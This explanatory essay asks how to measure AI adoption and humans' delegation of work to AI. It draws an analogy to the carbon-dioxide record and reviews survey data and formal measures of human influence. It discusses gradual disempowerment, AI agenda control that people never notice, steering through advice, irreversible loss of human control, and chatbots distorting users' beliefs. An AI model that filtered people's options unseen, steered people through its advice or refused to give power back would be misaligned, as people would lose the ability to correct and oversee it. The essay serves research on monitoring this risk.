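# Measuring the spread of AI and human delegation to it over the long run

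## What a series on handing work to AI would have to measure

Since chatbots reached the general public at the end of 2022, many organizations have begun to measure how far artificial intelligence has spread. The AI they track is mostly software that produces text, images or computer code on request, and that increasingly carries out multi-step tasks without a person guiding each step. Statistical offices ask firms whether they use it, payment companies look at who pays for it, AI companies classify customers' conversations with their products, and academics survey workers or search published code for signs of it. Their results differ widely, largely because they measure different things.

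Some people want these numbers for ordinary economic reasons. Others worry that over decades people could hand so much work and so many decisions to AI that they lose their say in how society runs, without ever having chosen to. Climate scientists have a single number for tracking the main cause of a roughly similar slow process, global warming. It is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and the record goes back to 1958. Whether a comparable indicator could exist for AI depends first on what one would want to track.

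### One loan office, five quantities

An imaginary lender receives 1,000 loan applications a month and answers each with a letter. In its first year with AI, the staff use it to draft one letter in ten. In the second year, the AI drafts all of them. In the third, it also reads each application and recommends approval or rejection, and a loan officer signs off. In the fourth, it decides the 700 smallest applications by itself and still makes recommendations on the rest.

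| | Uses AI? | Letters drafted by AI | Loans on which AI recommends | Loans that AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Yes | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2 | Yes | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 3 | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Year 4 | Yes | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

The series would leave out capability, meaning what AI can do. Software good enough to judge small loans may be on the market before a lender buys any. Tests of AI models measure capability, so scores can jump without any change in how offices work.

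Adoption is whether a firm or person uses AI at all in a stated period. All four answers in the adoption column are the same. Diffusion is the spread of adoption across many firms, people, tasks and countries over time. Depth of use is how much adopters use AI, measured in hours, tasks or output. Measured in letters, it rises tenfold between the first year and the second, while adoption does not change.

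Delegation means that an AI system takes over a task or decision from a person. The lender delegates the first drafts of its letters early and most of its lending decisions only in year four, at least on paper. Year three is harder to classify. An officer who rejects a fifth of the recommendations is clearly still deciding, while one who signs all thousand in an afternoon probably isn't, although good recommendations would also lead to very few rejections.

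No column measures loss of influence. Suppose that in year four the lender delegates 700 decisions a month, but the owners can rewrite the lending rules overnight, the officers still know how to assess an application by hand, and a refused applicant can get a person to look again. People have then given up fairly little influence. They have given up much more if the experienced officers have left, the owners are afraid to overrule the software because rivals with the same software lend more cheaply, and nobody at the lender can explain a refusal. The delegated share is 70% in both cases. Influence can also move between people. If the officers lose it and the owners gain it, that is serious, but it is different from people as a whole having less influence.

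### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the long-run worry that people could lose influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces them. It argues that these systems serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems also need people. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend, while governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, some of whom may refuse an order. AI that does the work better or more cheaply weakens that need, and votes and strikes then lose much of their force. Competition pushes firms and states to hand over more, since those that hold back lose ground. People's loss of influence in one sphere also spreads to others, as when companies use economic power to gain political influence. All this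 can happen without any AI system rebelling or even disobeying. The paper compares the result to a rentier state, whose government relies largely on income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens.

This is a hypothesis, and people who take it seriously disagree about how worried to be. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says in its profile of the problem, *Gradual disempowerment*, that it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. It lists several reasons for doubt, including that advanced AI may itself help people through the difficulty, that the damage may stop well short of catastrophe, and that a future in which humans matter less might not be bad.

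The argument depends on two claims, either of which could fail separately. The first is that more delegation makes institutions need people less, and the second is that institutions serve people worse when they need them less. The oil states are evidence only about the second. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a stage in which output grows and people get richer while the share of economic decisions that people make shrinks. Ordinary economic statistics would look healthy during that stage, which is the best reason for a separate series on delegation.

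### Why carbon dioxide works as an indicator

Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring carbon dioxide on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa in March 1958. The average for 1959, the first full year, was 315.98 parts per million (ppm), according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's annual file (NOAA, 2024). *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, gives 427.0 ppm for 2025, the latest complete year.

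Tans and Thoning (2008) explain in *How CO2 is Measured* that parts per million (ppm) means the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of air after the instrument has removed the water vapour. Dry air at 413 ppm would measure 400.6 ppm if water vapour were added until it made up 3% of the air. That drop is larger than four years of the recent rise, even though the amount of carbon dioxide would be the same. Drying the air prevents humidity from changing the total used to calculate the share. Shares of AI work are also affected by changes in the total, but they have no equivalent correction. If the imaginary lender opened a website for tiny cash advances and let software decide them all, the share of its decisions made by AI would jump even if its officers still made every decision they had made before.

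One station can represent the whole globe because the atmosphere mixes carbon dioxide. The Mauna Loa observatory sits at 3,400 metres, surrounded by miles of bare lava, and the air that reaches it has often gone days without gaining or losing much of the gas. Tans and Thoning still exclude the hours in which local plants or shifting winds may have disturbed the reading, and in 2014 only 38% of hours passed every filter. The filtered result is very close to the world average. NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026), which draws on air samples from remote sites across the globe, gives 425.62 ppm for 2025, about a third of a percent below the Mauna Loa figure. Near the ground at a television mast in a Wisconsin forest, by contrast, the night-time build-up of the gas depends more on the weather than on how much the plants and soil release. AI use is not mixed the way the atmosphere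 is, so data from one AI company's customers, or from the firms of one rich country, are much more like the forest readings than the Mauna Loa ones.

Calibration lets outsiders trust the carbon dioxide readings. About every two weeks, NOAA's staff run five cylinders of air with known carbon dioxide content through the analyser. They trace those cylinders back to 15 primary standards, whose content the laboratory calculates from pressure, volume and temperature. When NOAA replaced its infrared analyser in 2019 with a laser instrument that works on a different principle, the cylinders tied the new readings to the old scale. Scripps keeps its own scale, analyser and filtering rules, and its monthly averages differed from NOAA's by 0.07 ppm on average between 1974 and 2019. A volcanic eruption interrupted the measurements in November 2022, and NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*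 (2026) fills the gap until July 2023 with observations from Maunakea, about 21 miles to the north.

The gas also accumulates. Roughly half of what fuel burning releases stays in the air, and the World Meteorological Organization, in a statement carried by YubaNet, says that today's emissions will affect the climate for hundreds of years. The concentration is therefore a running total of past emissions, minus what oceans and plants have taken up. It shows a clear trend over decades but is a poor guide to any single year's emissions. It rose by 3.58 ppm from 2023 to 2024 and by 2.68 ppm the following year, and Betts and colleagues warn that over such short periods natural swings, chiefly the El Niño and La Niña cycle, can outweigh the effect of changes in emissions.

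Delegation may not accumulate in this way. The lender could quickly take back its 700 decisions if it still employs people who can make them. If anything accumulates, it is more likely to be the loss of skills and jobs, which a count of AI use would miss.

### From concentration to warming

What makes the record matter is that physicists can turn it into heat. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that a change in the air brings about, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001, from the United Nations body that assesses climate science, lists a simple approximation based on calculations by Gunnar Myhre and others:

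ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here ΔF is the forcing, C the present concentration, C₀ the starting concentration and ln the natural logarithm. With 280 ppm as the pre-industrial level and 427.0 ppm as today's, the ratio is 1.525, its logarithm is 0.422, and 5.35 times that is 2.26 watts per square metre. The same calculation for 1959 gives 0.65, so the forcing has more than tripled over the record. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each extra ppm adds slightly less forcing than the one before, and every doubling adds the same 3.7 watts per square metre.

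The approximation has held up well. NOAA now uses newer equations, which give 2.37 watts for 2025, with an uncertainty of about 10%. Most of the difference from the older figure comes from quick adjustments in clouds, water vapour and air temperature, which only the newer method includes. Etminan, Myhre and colleagues (2016), in *Radiative forcing of carbon dioxide, methane, and nitrous oxide*, recalculated the forcing line by line through the spectrum and came within 1% of the IPCC's figure for the rise between 1750 and 2011. The plain logarithm falls about 10% short only at around 2,000 ppm, far above any concentration in the Mauna Loa record.

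The link between forcing and temperature is less precise. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) trace the steps from emissions to concentrations, forcing and warming. They estimate that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C in 2025 compared with 1850–1900. Their estimate for the average of the last ten years is 1.24 °C, with a range from 1.0 to 1.5 °C. These estimates also include the effects of other gases and cooling particles. Measuring carbon dioxide therefore tracks the largest cause of warming, but scientists still have to measure the harm separately.

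When Keeling began his series, scientists already knew roughly what it would mean, because John Tyndall had published on how gases absorb heat in 1861 and Svante Arrhenius on carbon dioxide and temperature in 1896. For delegation to AI, nobody has an equation that converts a share of delegated decisions into an amount of lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures but concede that many of the systems concerned have no external reference point to measure against.

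### Six tests for an AI series

Carbon dioxide suggests what to ask of any candidate.

1. Fixed unit: the number counts the same thing every year and everywhere, over a denominator that does not shift for unrelated reasons.
2. Full coverage: it takes in all of the activity in question, or a sample that demonstrably stands for all of it.
3. Repeatable by outsiders: people with no tie to the publisher can make the measurement themselves and get nearly the same answer.
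4. Late saturation: the number still has plenty of room to move long after AI use has become ordinary.
5. Known link to the harm: evidence from outside the series connects a change in the number with a change in people's influence.
6. Usable for decades: the definition, the data and the funding can outlive today's products, companies and governments.

The list omits accumulation, which is useful in measuring carbon dioxide, because a good measure of delegation should fall if people go back to making decisions themselves.

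These tests conflict with one another. A company that runs an AI service can count every conversation on it, but outsiders cannot repeat the count without the company's records. A survey is easier for outsiders to repeat but depends on what respondents know, and a lender's receptionist may not know what the underwriting software does. A narrow unit such as "letters drafted by AI" is clear but will probably seem outdated in twenty years. A broad one such as "uses AI" will last, but its meaning will shift as AI is built into ordinary office software. Even a high-quality series may not last. Forster and colleagues report that political and public funding decisions now threaten some of the ocean and satellite measurements on which climate monitoring relies.

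### Saturation

Adoption of a new technology typically follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle, and then flattens as the share of adopters nears 100%. The usual formula is the logistic, in which the share t years after the halfway point is 1/(1 + e^(−kt)) and k sets the pace. If k is 1, adoption is 50% at the halfway point, 73% a year later, 88% after two years, 95% after three and 99% after five. The speed of adoption is proportional to the share that has adopted times the share that has not, so adoption slows when few non-adopters remain. Saturation is the point at which the share is so close to 100% that it no longer shows further change.

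Depth of use need not slow down when adoption does. Suppose that each adopter's use doubles every year. If adoption rises from 95% to 99% between the third year and the fifth, total use more than quadruples. Anyone tracking only adoption would wrongly conclude that growth had stopped.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries. They found that a technology's spread does not follow a logistic curve when the data include how intensively people use it. For example, the number of telephone calls can keep growing after every household has a telephone.

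Every share has a ceiling. This is true of parts per million too, but 427 per million is too far below the ceiling for it to matter in practice. The lender reaches 100% for letters in its second year, and by the fourth the share of its lending decisions made by AI can rise only thirty more points. A plain count of tasks or hours has no ceiling, but it can keep rising while people do as much work as before, because AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done.

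## Proposals for measuring human influence directly

A count of delegated tasks, even one with no upper limit, still has to be linked to human influence. Several researchers have tried to avoid that step by defining human influence and suggesting how to measure it directly. Most of this work is theoretical, and some of the quantities it defines would be very hard to estimate for a real country.

### The metrics in *Gradual Disempowerment*

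Kulveit and colleagues list things to track in the economy, culture and politics, but don't say where the data would come from. The table gives the main ones, the data each would require, and where that data is likely to be.

| Metric | Data it needs | Where the data are |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour's and capital's | Income that AI earns | National accounts separate pay from profits, and AI's part is mixed in with the profits |
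| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | A list of such decisions and who made each | Board minutes and approval logs, mostly private |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Payments that software starts and no person approves | Banks see the payment, but usually only the payer knows who approved it |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Wealth by industry and a rule for sorting industries | Official statistics cover industries, and the sorting rule is the hard part |
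| Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI | Audience figures and a way to recognize AI content | Platforms hold the audience figures |
| Personal relationships between people and AI | How many people have them, and how close they are | Surveys, and the records of AI companies |
| Complexity of legislation | The text of the laws | Public in most democracies |
| AI's role in legal processes, policy and propaganda | Who or what drafted and decided | Scattered among courts, ministries and campaigns |
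| Whether democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes | What people wanted and what governments then did | Polls, election results and laws, mostly public |

AI's share of GDP may be the hardest of these measures to define. Suppose the imaginary lender used to pay two officers a total of $10,000 a month for the 700 decisions it now leaves to software, and the software costs $200 a month. The software company receives the $200, and the other $9,800 becomes profit for the lender, which looks like any other return on capital. AI's share is therefore $200 if one counts payments for the software and $10,000 if one counts the work it replaced. As software gets cheaper, the payments can shrink while delegation grows.

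The share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI is hard to measure because it depends on which decisions count as major. A retailer's million automatic price changes may matter more to its customers than a merger its directors debated, but only the merger would be listed as a major decision. It can also be unclear whether a decision was made mainly by AI. When a lender's officers sign off on AI recommendations, an outsider can't tell who is deciding.

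Unsupervised spending looks more promising. Money is a fixed unit after correcting for inflation, the total has no ceiling, and banks could in principle ask payers to mark every payment that no person approved. However, the series would start above zero because software has bought shares and advertising space for years without anyone approving each purchase, and someone would have to decide how much of that older software counts as AI. The total also would not show how easily the owners could stop the spending.

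The complexity of legislation is the easiest to measure. Anyone can count the words and cross-references in a country's statutes, and old statutes would extend the series far into the past. Kulveit and colleagues propose it as a proxy for laws that people can no longer understand, but it is probably a weak one. Tax codes grew very long without AI, and a citizen with a good chatbot may understand a long law better than earlier citizens understood short ones. Measured complexity could even fall while human influence declined, if AI drafted short, clear laws that no legislator had thought about.

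Unlike the others, the last row of the table concerns influence itself. If majorities keep voting for things that don't happen, people have lost influence, whatever the reason. But the reason might be lobbying or a deadlocked parliament, so a decline in influence would not by itself show that AI was involved.

### The objection that use is not disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everybody used AI to write all their code, for example, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many people would consider it a good thing.

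The share of code written by AI doesn't measure whether people have gained or lost by using it. The share is 100% both when someone who could never program builds a working tool in an afternoon and when a bank's engineers can no longer follow their own AI-written payment system. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview from the US policy research organization RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies how AI erodes human agency, reports gaining agency from AI in many ways, for instance by building apps and simulations that had seemed out of reach.

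This seems right as an objection to treating adoption as the harm itself. It is a weaker objection to using adoption as an indicator, since carbon dioxide isn't the harm either. But more carbon dioxide always adds to the forcing, whereas more AI use might raise a person's influence in one setting and lower it in another, which would make a total across settings almost meaningless. Whether more delegation usually goes with less influence is an empirical question.

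The post first suggests reading adoption figures alongside interviews and other studies of the people using AI in the sector concerned. That would work well for a single point in time, but interviews are expensive to repeat for decades, and interviewers' questions change over the years. The post's other suggestions are meant to measure influence more directly: formal measures of power, people's ability to predict a system, their own reports, and tests of whether they approve AI's decisions without scrutiny.

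### Counting coalitions

The formal approach needs a definition of power that applies to groups, since most important decisions involve more than one person. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) takes its definition from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left.

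Suppose the lender has a committee of five people who settle its largest loans by majority vote. Any group of three, four or five can decide a loan by voting together, which makes 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 decisive coalitions. Only the ten groups of three are minimal, because a larger group still wins after losing a member.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. If the lender replaces committee members with AI systems one at a time, the minimal size stays at three but the membership changes.

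| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three people can still decide every loan themselves if they all agree. With three, no loan can be approved without an AI vote, and the AI members can approve or refuse any loan on their own. The third replacement therefore matters most. The mean number of people in a minimal coalition does not show this change, because it falls by 0.6 with every replacement.

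Counting the all-human coalitions has nearly the opposite fault, because the count can fall sharply when people have lost almost no influence. It drops from ten to four at the first replacement, though the four remaining people have hardly lost anything. The effect is greater in larger bodies. In a parliament of 101 with ten AI members, fewer than one minimal coalition in a thousand is all-human, yet any 51 of the 91 people can still pass any bill. This is a problem for Moon and Boudreaux, who want to use their metrics to compare very different domains. The simplest test, whether any all-human decisive coalition still exists, may be the best. A regulator could write that into a rule, and Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum requirements for human presence in democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure.

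They describe three pathways by which people lose influence. One is AI enfranchisement, shown in the table, in which AI systems join the group that decides. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold decision-making roles. If the lender cuts its committee from five people to three, two of them can decide, so the minimal coalitions shrink even though every member is human.

The third pathway is agenda control, in which the AI shapes which options people see. Suppose software discards nine in ten large loan applications before the committee meets. The committee still has its ten all-human coalitions for the applications that reach it, so the count misses the filter's influence. Treating the filter as part of the decision corrects the count. Approving a loan then requires the software to pass the application and three members to vote for it, so all ten minimal coalitions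 include the software and none is all-human. But somebody has to know that the filter exists. Boudreaux told RAND that this pathway would be practically invisible, because people would never hear of the options the AI had excluded.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Any group that gets its way must contain that entire coalition, so everyone outside it is irrelevant. Taken literally, this condition does not require AI, since one director who decides everything alone also satisfies it. Five AI members who vote independently do not satisfy it, because they still form ten different minimal coalitions.

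If three AI members are copies of the same model and always vote alike, they amount to one member with three votes, so the lender would reach the end state with two people still on the committee. Anyone applying these metrics therefore has to decide how many separate AI systems there are, and that decision could easily determine the result.

Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as the point where the change becomes irreversible. The coalition structure alone can't establish that, since the lender's shareholders might still be able to abolish the committee. In the interview, Boudreaux gives three practical reasons why reversal would be difficult, each of which needs its own evidence. The AI systems would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many decision-making structures at once would be costly and complicated.

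### The power of an adviser

Coalition counts also seem to miss the influence of advice that people always follow. Suppose all five committee members are human, each consults an assistant running on the same model, and each votes as the assistant recommends. All ten minimal coalitions would then consist entirely of humans, even though the model's recommendations determine every loan decision.

Some formal measures look at what a person's actions do to the world, without asking about votes. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a measure called empowerment to study how an AI that helps one person can reduce the influence of a bystander. Empowerment is the mutual information between someone's actions and the states that follow, over some stretch of time. In symbols,

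I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

where A is the action, S the resulting state, and H the uncertainty about the state in bits. The formula gives how much less uncertain the outcome becomes once one knows what the person did.

For example, if a loan officer approves half of all applications and the decision always stands, knowing the decision removes all uncertainty about the outcome, and the officer's empowerment is 1 bit. If faulty software then replaces a random half of the decisions with coin tosses, the outcome matches the officer's choice 75% of the time. Knowing the choice now leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment falls to 0.19 bits. The officer has lost about four-fifths of the measured influence, though the software interfered with only half the decisions.

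Both outcomes remain possible throughout, so a measure of only which states are still reachable would not change. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* prefers empowerment to such measures because other people's actions alone can keep a state reachable.

But empowerment also fails to measure the influence of advice. A loan officer who copies every recommendation still scores 1 bit, because the officer's signature determines whether each loan is approved.

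*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers this case, in which an AI can act only by sending messages to a person. It defines power differently for each. The person's power is what they can still secure. The AI's power is how far it can move the world, including by doing damage, from the course the person would otherwise have taken. The paper sets four conditions for such measures. First, they must not depend on a probability distribution over possible goals, because the person has one set of goals. Second, they must measure steering rather than luck. Third, the AI's power must be exactly zero if its messages have no effect, and must equal that of an AI acting directly if the person always complies. Fourth, subtraction should yield a single number for the loss, which is the gap between what the person could have attained at the start and what actually happens.

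In principle, the condition about compliance determines how much power the software has in the lender's third year. It has none if the officers would ignore its recommendations. If they would sign whatever it recommends, it has as much power as in year four, when it decides by itself.

Suppose the officers sign all 1,000 of the software's recommendations in a month, but would have decided 40 of the cases differently without it. The software changed those 40 decisions, and could perhaps have changed all 1,000 if the officers would have signed bad recommendations too. A record of rejected recommendations can't show how many decisions the software changed or how many it could have changed. Having officers assess a random sample of applications before seeing any recommendation would estimate the first number. Measuring the second requires deliberately giving them wrong recommendations.

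Such experiments are feasible in a loan office. The definitions are harder to extend to a whole economy, because they need a set of possible actions, a set of outcomes, and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. The LessWrong post also notes, in discussing formal measures, that someone holding a remote control for the universe isn't particularly empowered if they don't know what the buttons do.

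### Asking people and testing them

That example leads to the post's second alternative, which counts people as less empowered if they are less able to predict important features of how a system behaves. An artist who can realize a particular vision has more power over a picture than someone who types prompts and picks the best result, which is closer to curating. One reader replied that writing sound waves directly in code can produce any sound, but people find it much easier to compose at a piano.

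Prediction is fairly easy to test. The lender could show its officers 100 applications and ask them what the software will decide. It would have to allow for base rates. If the software approves 90% of applications, an officer who says "approve" every time would be right about 90 times. A high score would not prove much by itself either, since an applicant whom the software has refused five times can predict the sixth refusal.

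Self-report has a longer history than the other proposals in this section. *Concepts and Measures of Agency Empowerment and Related Issues* (2022) describes a common survey question in developing countries about who in the household usually makes a given decision. The possible answers are the respondent, the husband or partner, both jointly, someone else, or other. The Demographic and Health Surveys use the question for major purchases, healthcare and visits to relatives, and other surveys extend it to voting, religion and children's schooling. Adding "a computer program" to the answers would be easy, and the question might still make sense in fifty years because it names a decision rather than a product. However, it would cover only decisions that people know about. Boudreaux also expects that losing agency could feel like a convenience or a relief, in which case people might report being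 content.

Researchers can also study conversation records instead of asking people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks in real conversations with an AI system for signs that a user has taken on a distorted belief, adopted a value judgment that isn't really their own, or acted on either. Signs of distorted belief rose markedly from June 2025, and signs of distorted action rose more slowly from a lower level. The paper also tracks conditions that make such harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability, which reached a moderate level in about 4% of interactions by November 2025. These trends come from conversations that users had rated, so part of the rise could come from a change in which users give ratings. They also concern harm to individuals, so they could miss a country losing control of its institutions if none of its citizens believed something false about their chatbot.

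The post's last proposal is to red-team the human overseer by sending people cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. This is the same experiment as the one with wrong recommendations, and it catches an officer who signs everything. A reader pointed out that it mostly catches failures that are easy to stage. If an officer correctly flags a bad decision, the test would record a success even if the institution refused to act because it feared liability, or took months to respond.

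None of these tests covers what happens after people notice that they have delegated too much to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human agency as a number between 0 and 1, purely as conceptual shorthand, and treats the chance of permanently losing that agency separately. People can depend heavily on AI and still have meaningful agency if their institutions let them challenge its decisions and revise the arrangements for using it. In the paper's account, the existential concern begins when people permanently lose the means to make such revisions.

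Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires people who still know how to do the work. In June 2026, RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Without waiting for such an audit, a lender could switch off its software one day a year and measure how long its officers take to process applications and how many of their decisions hold up.

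## Surveys of businesses

Statistical offices measure adoption by asking firms whether they use AI, and some have now asked for long enough to see a trend. The US Census Bureau asks every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). This survey provides one of the most detailed records of business adoption anywhere, although the Bureau has changed the question twice since late 2025.

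### How the Census Bureau asks

Every year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of roughly 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business hears from it every twelve weeks. The questionnaire has 24 questions about the past two weeks and the next six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). A two-week period is easy to remember, but it misses occasional use. If the imaginary lender's staff drafted letters with AI in December but without it in early January, the lender would count as a non-user in January.

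Consecutive values in the series come from different panels, and only values twelve weeks apart come from the same one. About once a year the Bureau replaces the whole sample, so values twelve weeks apart also come from different panels if the replacement falls between them.

The survey covers businesses with employees, including very small ones, but excludes farms, railways, religious organizations and government. The exclusion of government matters most here because the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is partly about states needing fewer people, and business surveys would not show a ministry handing its casework to software.

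Answering is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Bureau study, reports a response rate of around 10% for the winter of 2025–26, when about 117,000 businesses replied. The Bureau gives more weight to replies from under-represented groups, defined by state, industry and number of employees. This weighting can't correct for AI users being more likely to answer than similar firms that don't use AI. Suppose 20% of firms use AI, and 12% of them reply, compared with 9.5% of other firms. The overall response rate is then 10%, but 24% of the replies come from AI users.

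### From 3.7% to about 10%

The US Census Bureau first asked about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms said they had used it in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The rate was 5.7% in December 2024 and rose from 7.4% to 9.2% during the second quarter of 2025 (Gizmodo, 2025). By September 2025 it had reached about 10%, up 3.9 percentage points (68%) in a year, according to a US Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

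The share of firms using AI started at between 3% and 5% in every size group. By September 2025 it ranged from 7% to 13% and was highest among the largest firms. But in the summer of 2025 a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show use falling from about 14% to 12% at firms with 250 or more employees. Gizmodo questioned whether AI was more a fad than a vital business tool. In November The Economist estimated that the employment-weighted rate, which weights each firm by its number of workers, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and described demand as "surprisingly flimsy".

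The fall was weak evidence for that. Only about 2.2% of the businesses that answered in late 2025, roughly 440 firms per survey, had 250 or more employees. For a simple random sample of that size, an estimate of 12% has a 90% margin of error of about 2.5 points. Averaging six surveys, as Apollo's chart did, cuts that to about one point, so chance could explain some of the fall but probably not all of it. The Bureau also started a new sample on 14 July 2025, around the time the line turned down, so the chart may partly have compared different firms.

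The Economist was reacting to figures that the Bureau released on 20 November. They were the last collected under the original question, which the Bureau had replaced three days earlier.

### The question widens in November 2025

The U.S. Census Bureau originally asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It worded this cautiously to catch significant uses and, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails. Since 17 November 2025 it has instead asked about use in "any of its business functions". In its first year with AI, the imaginary lender uses the software to draft one letter in ten. It might well have answered no to the original question, because it produces loans rather than letters, but it would have to answer yes to the new one.

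A federal government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change. When the survey resumed, the rate was 17.3%, up from about 10%. It is implausible that adoption rose by nearly three-quarters in six weeks, so most of the jump must be a series break, meaning a change of question, definition or method after which old and new values cannot be compared.

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* mentions an unnamed Census economist who opposed the change in wording because it meant losing the trend from 2023 to 2025. Ramp, which sells payment cards to companies and publishes its own adoption figures, supported the change, arguing that a huge share of American work happens in the back office. Both points seem right. The new question is better for studying delegation, since much of it may start with letters and accounts, but the Bureau could have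 kept the trend as well.

### Why the old and new series can't simply be joined

The usual way to join two series is a splice. One divides the first new value by the last old value and multiplies the whole old series by the result:

spliced value = old value × (17.3 / 10) = old value × 1.73

An equally simple method adds the difference, 7.3 points, to every old value. Both methods make the two series meet in autumn 2025, but their results differ more the further back one goes.

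| | Original question | Multiplied by 1.73 | 7.3 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| December 2024 | 5.7% | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Autumn 2025 | 10% | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The adoption rate for the two weeks to 1 November 2026 was 25.0%. Adoption has therefore nearly quadrupled since September 2023 in the multiplied series, but only slightly more than doubled in the other series.

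The original question missed firms that used AI only outside production, and each method relies on an assumption about how many there were. Multiplying is accurate only if there were always 73 of them for every 100 firms that used AI in production. Adding is accurate only if they made up 7.3% of all firms even in 2023, twice as many as the firms the Bureau was counting then. These firms may instead have been rare until office chatbots became common, in which case both methods overstate AI use in the early years.

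The ratio varies by industry and by question. Allen reports that the new wording raised the rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where firms apparently use AI much more in the office than on the factory floor. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), which describes the note's charts in words, gives about 14% of firms planning to use AI before the change and 21% after it, a ratio of 1.5. Some of the jump was real growth during the shutdown, since six weeks at the previous year's pace would have added nearly half a percentage point.

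The Bureau could have avoided most of this guesswork by temporarily sending the old question to a random half of each panel. About 20,000 businesses answer each survey, so two halves of 10,000 would have measured the gap between the wordings to within about a percentage point in two weeks, without growth in AI use affecting the comparison. This would give the ratio between the two wordings' results only for late 2025. Keeping a small group on the old question for a year or two would show whether that ratio drifts, which anyone extending the series back to 2023 needs to know.

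### Adoption by size of firm

Under the wider question, the rate rose only from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 17.5% in early February 2026. It then rose to 19.8% by mid-April, 21.8% by late July and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October. These figures are from a table that a consultant compiles from the Bureau's releases (Kent, 2026, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence*, averaged the six surveys up to that date for each size of firm.

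| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

About 30% of the largest firms were using AI in February, so the supposed decline of 2025 had no visible lasting effect. The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those a little larger, perhaps because more of them are young. Allen notes that other studies find young firms to be active AI users. Industry matters at least as much as size. In the survey that closed on 3 May, the Bureau found that 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail.

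### "Super Intelligence or SI"

Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), caused the second break less than a year after the first. President Trump signed the order on 29 September. It makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

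Since 19 October, the Bureau has therefore asked firms about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. The Bureau reworded its question 20 days after the order.

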